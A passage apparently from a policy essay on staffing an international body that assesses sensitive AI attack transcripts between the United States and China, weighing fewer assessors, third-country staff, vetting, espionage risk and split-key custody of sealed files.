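Showing the attack to fewer people makes a larger difference. With the original assumptions, including the 10 percent chance of direction, letting three assessors read it instead of 20 cuts the risk from 92 percent to 31 percent, even without clearances. Adding clearances lowers it only to 28 percent. The drawback is that a finding would rest on three people's judgement, and a government would need to influence fewer people to change it.

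### Staff from third countries

If American and Chinese assessors are likely to face pressure from their governments, the body could recruit from countries such as Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore instead. Neither government could then threaten an assessor's clearance or next government job.

The United States or China could still threaten or reward a neutral assessor's country. A small state that depends on American security guarantees or Chinese trade has reasons to please the government that provides them, and a scientist who hopes to work for an American AI company has reasons to please the United States. Both rivals' intelligence services would also know whom to recruit. The KGB recruited UN staff from other countries, and assessors with debts would be vulnerable even if they came from a neutral country such as Switzerland.

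Third-country staff would also need vetting, so the body would again have to choose whether to rely on a government for it. Washington might trust a British clearance even if Beijing did not, and the reverse could be true of a clearance from one of China's close partners. The most acceptable countries would be those that both governments considered honest and competent, and there may not be many. After the Cherkasov case, the body would also have to check every third-country passport with the country that issued it.

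Secrecy could even become harder. If both rivals already had an attack, an assessor from a third country could pass it to a government that didn't have it. Russia and the United States had a similar fear about IAEA inspectors and bomb designs.

A third-country team would also struggle to find experts, because the companies that employ most of the specialists are mainly American and Chinese. The team might have to ask the company's own engineers to explain the transcript, and would struggle to notice their mistakes. It could hire citizens of third countries who had worked in California or Beijing, but the rival government would ask about their former employers and friends.

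Third-country staff would be more useful in jobs that do not require them to understand an attack. They could keep the sealed transcripts, record who entered the reading room, chair meetings and check that each side had answered the other's objections. A dishonest custodian could still copy a file, so the body might encrypt the files and split the key between an American and a Chinese colleague. The custodian would then control access to the room but be unable to read the files.
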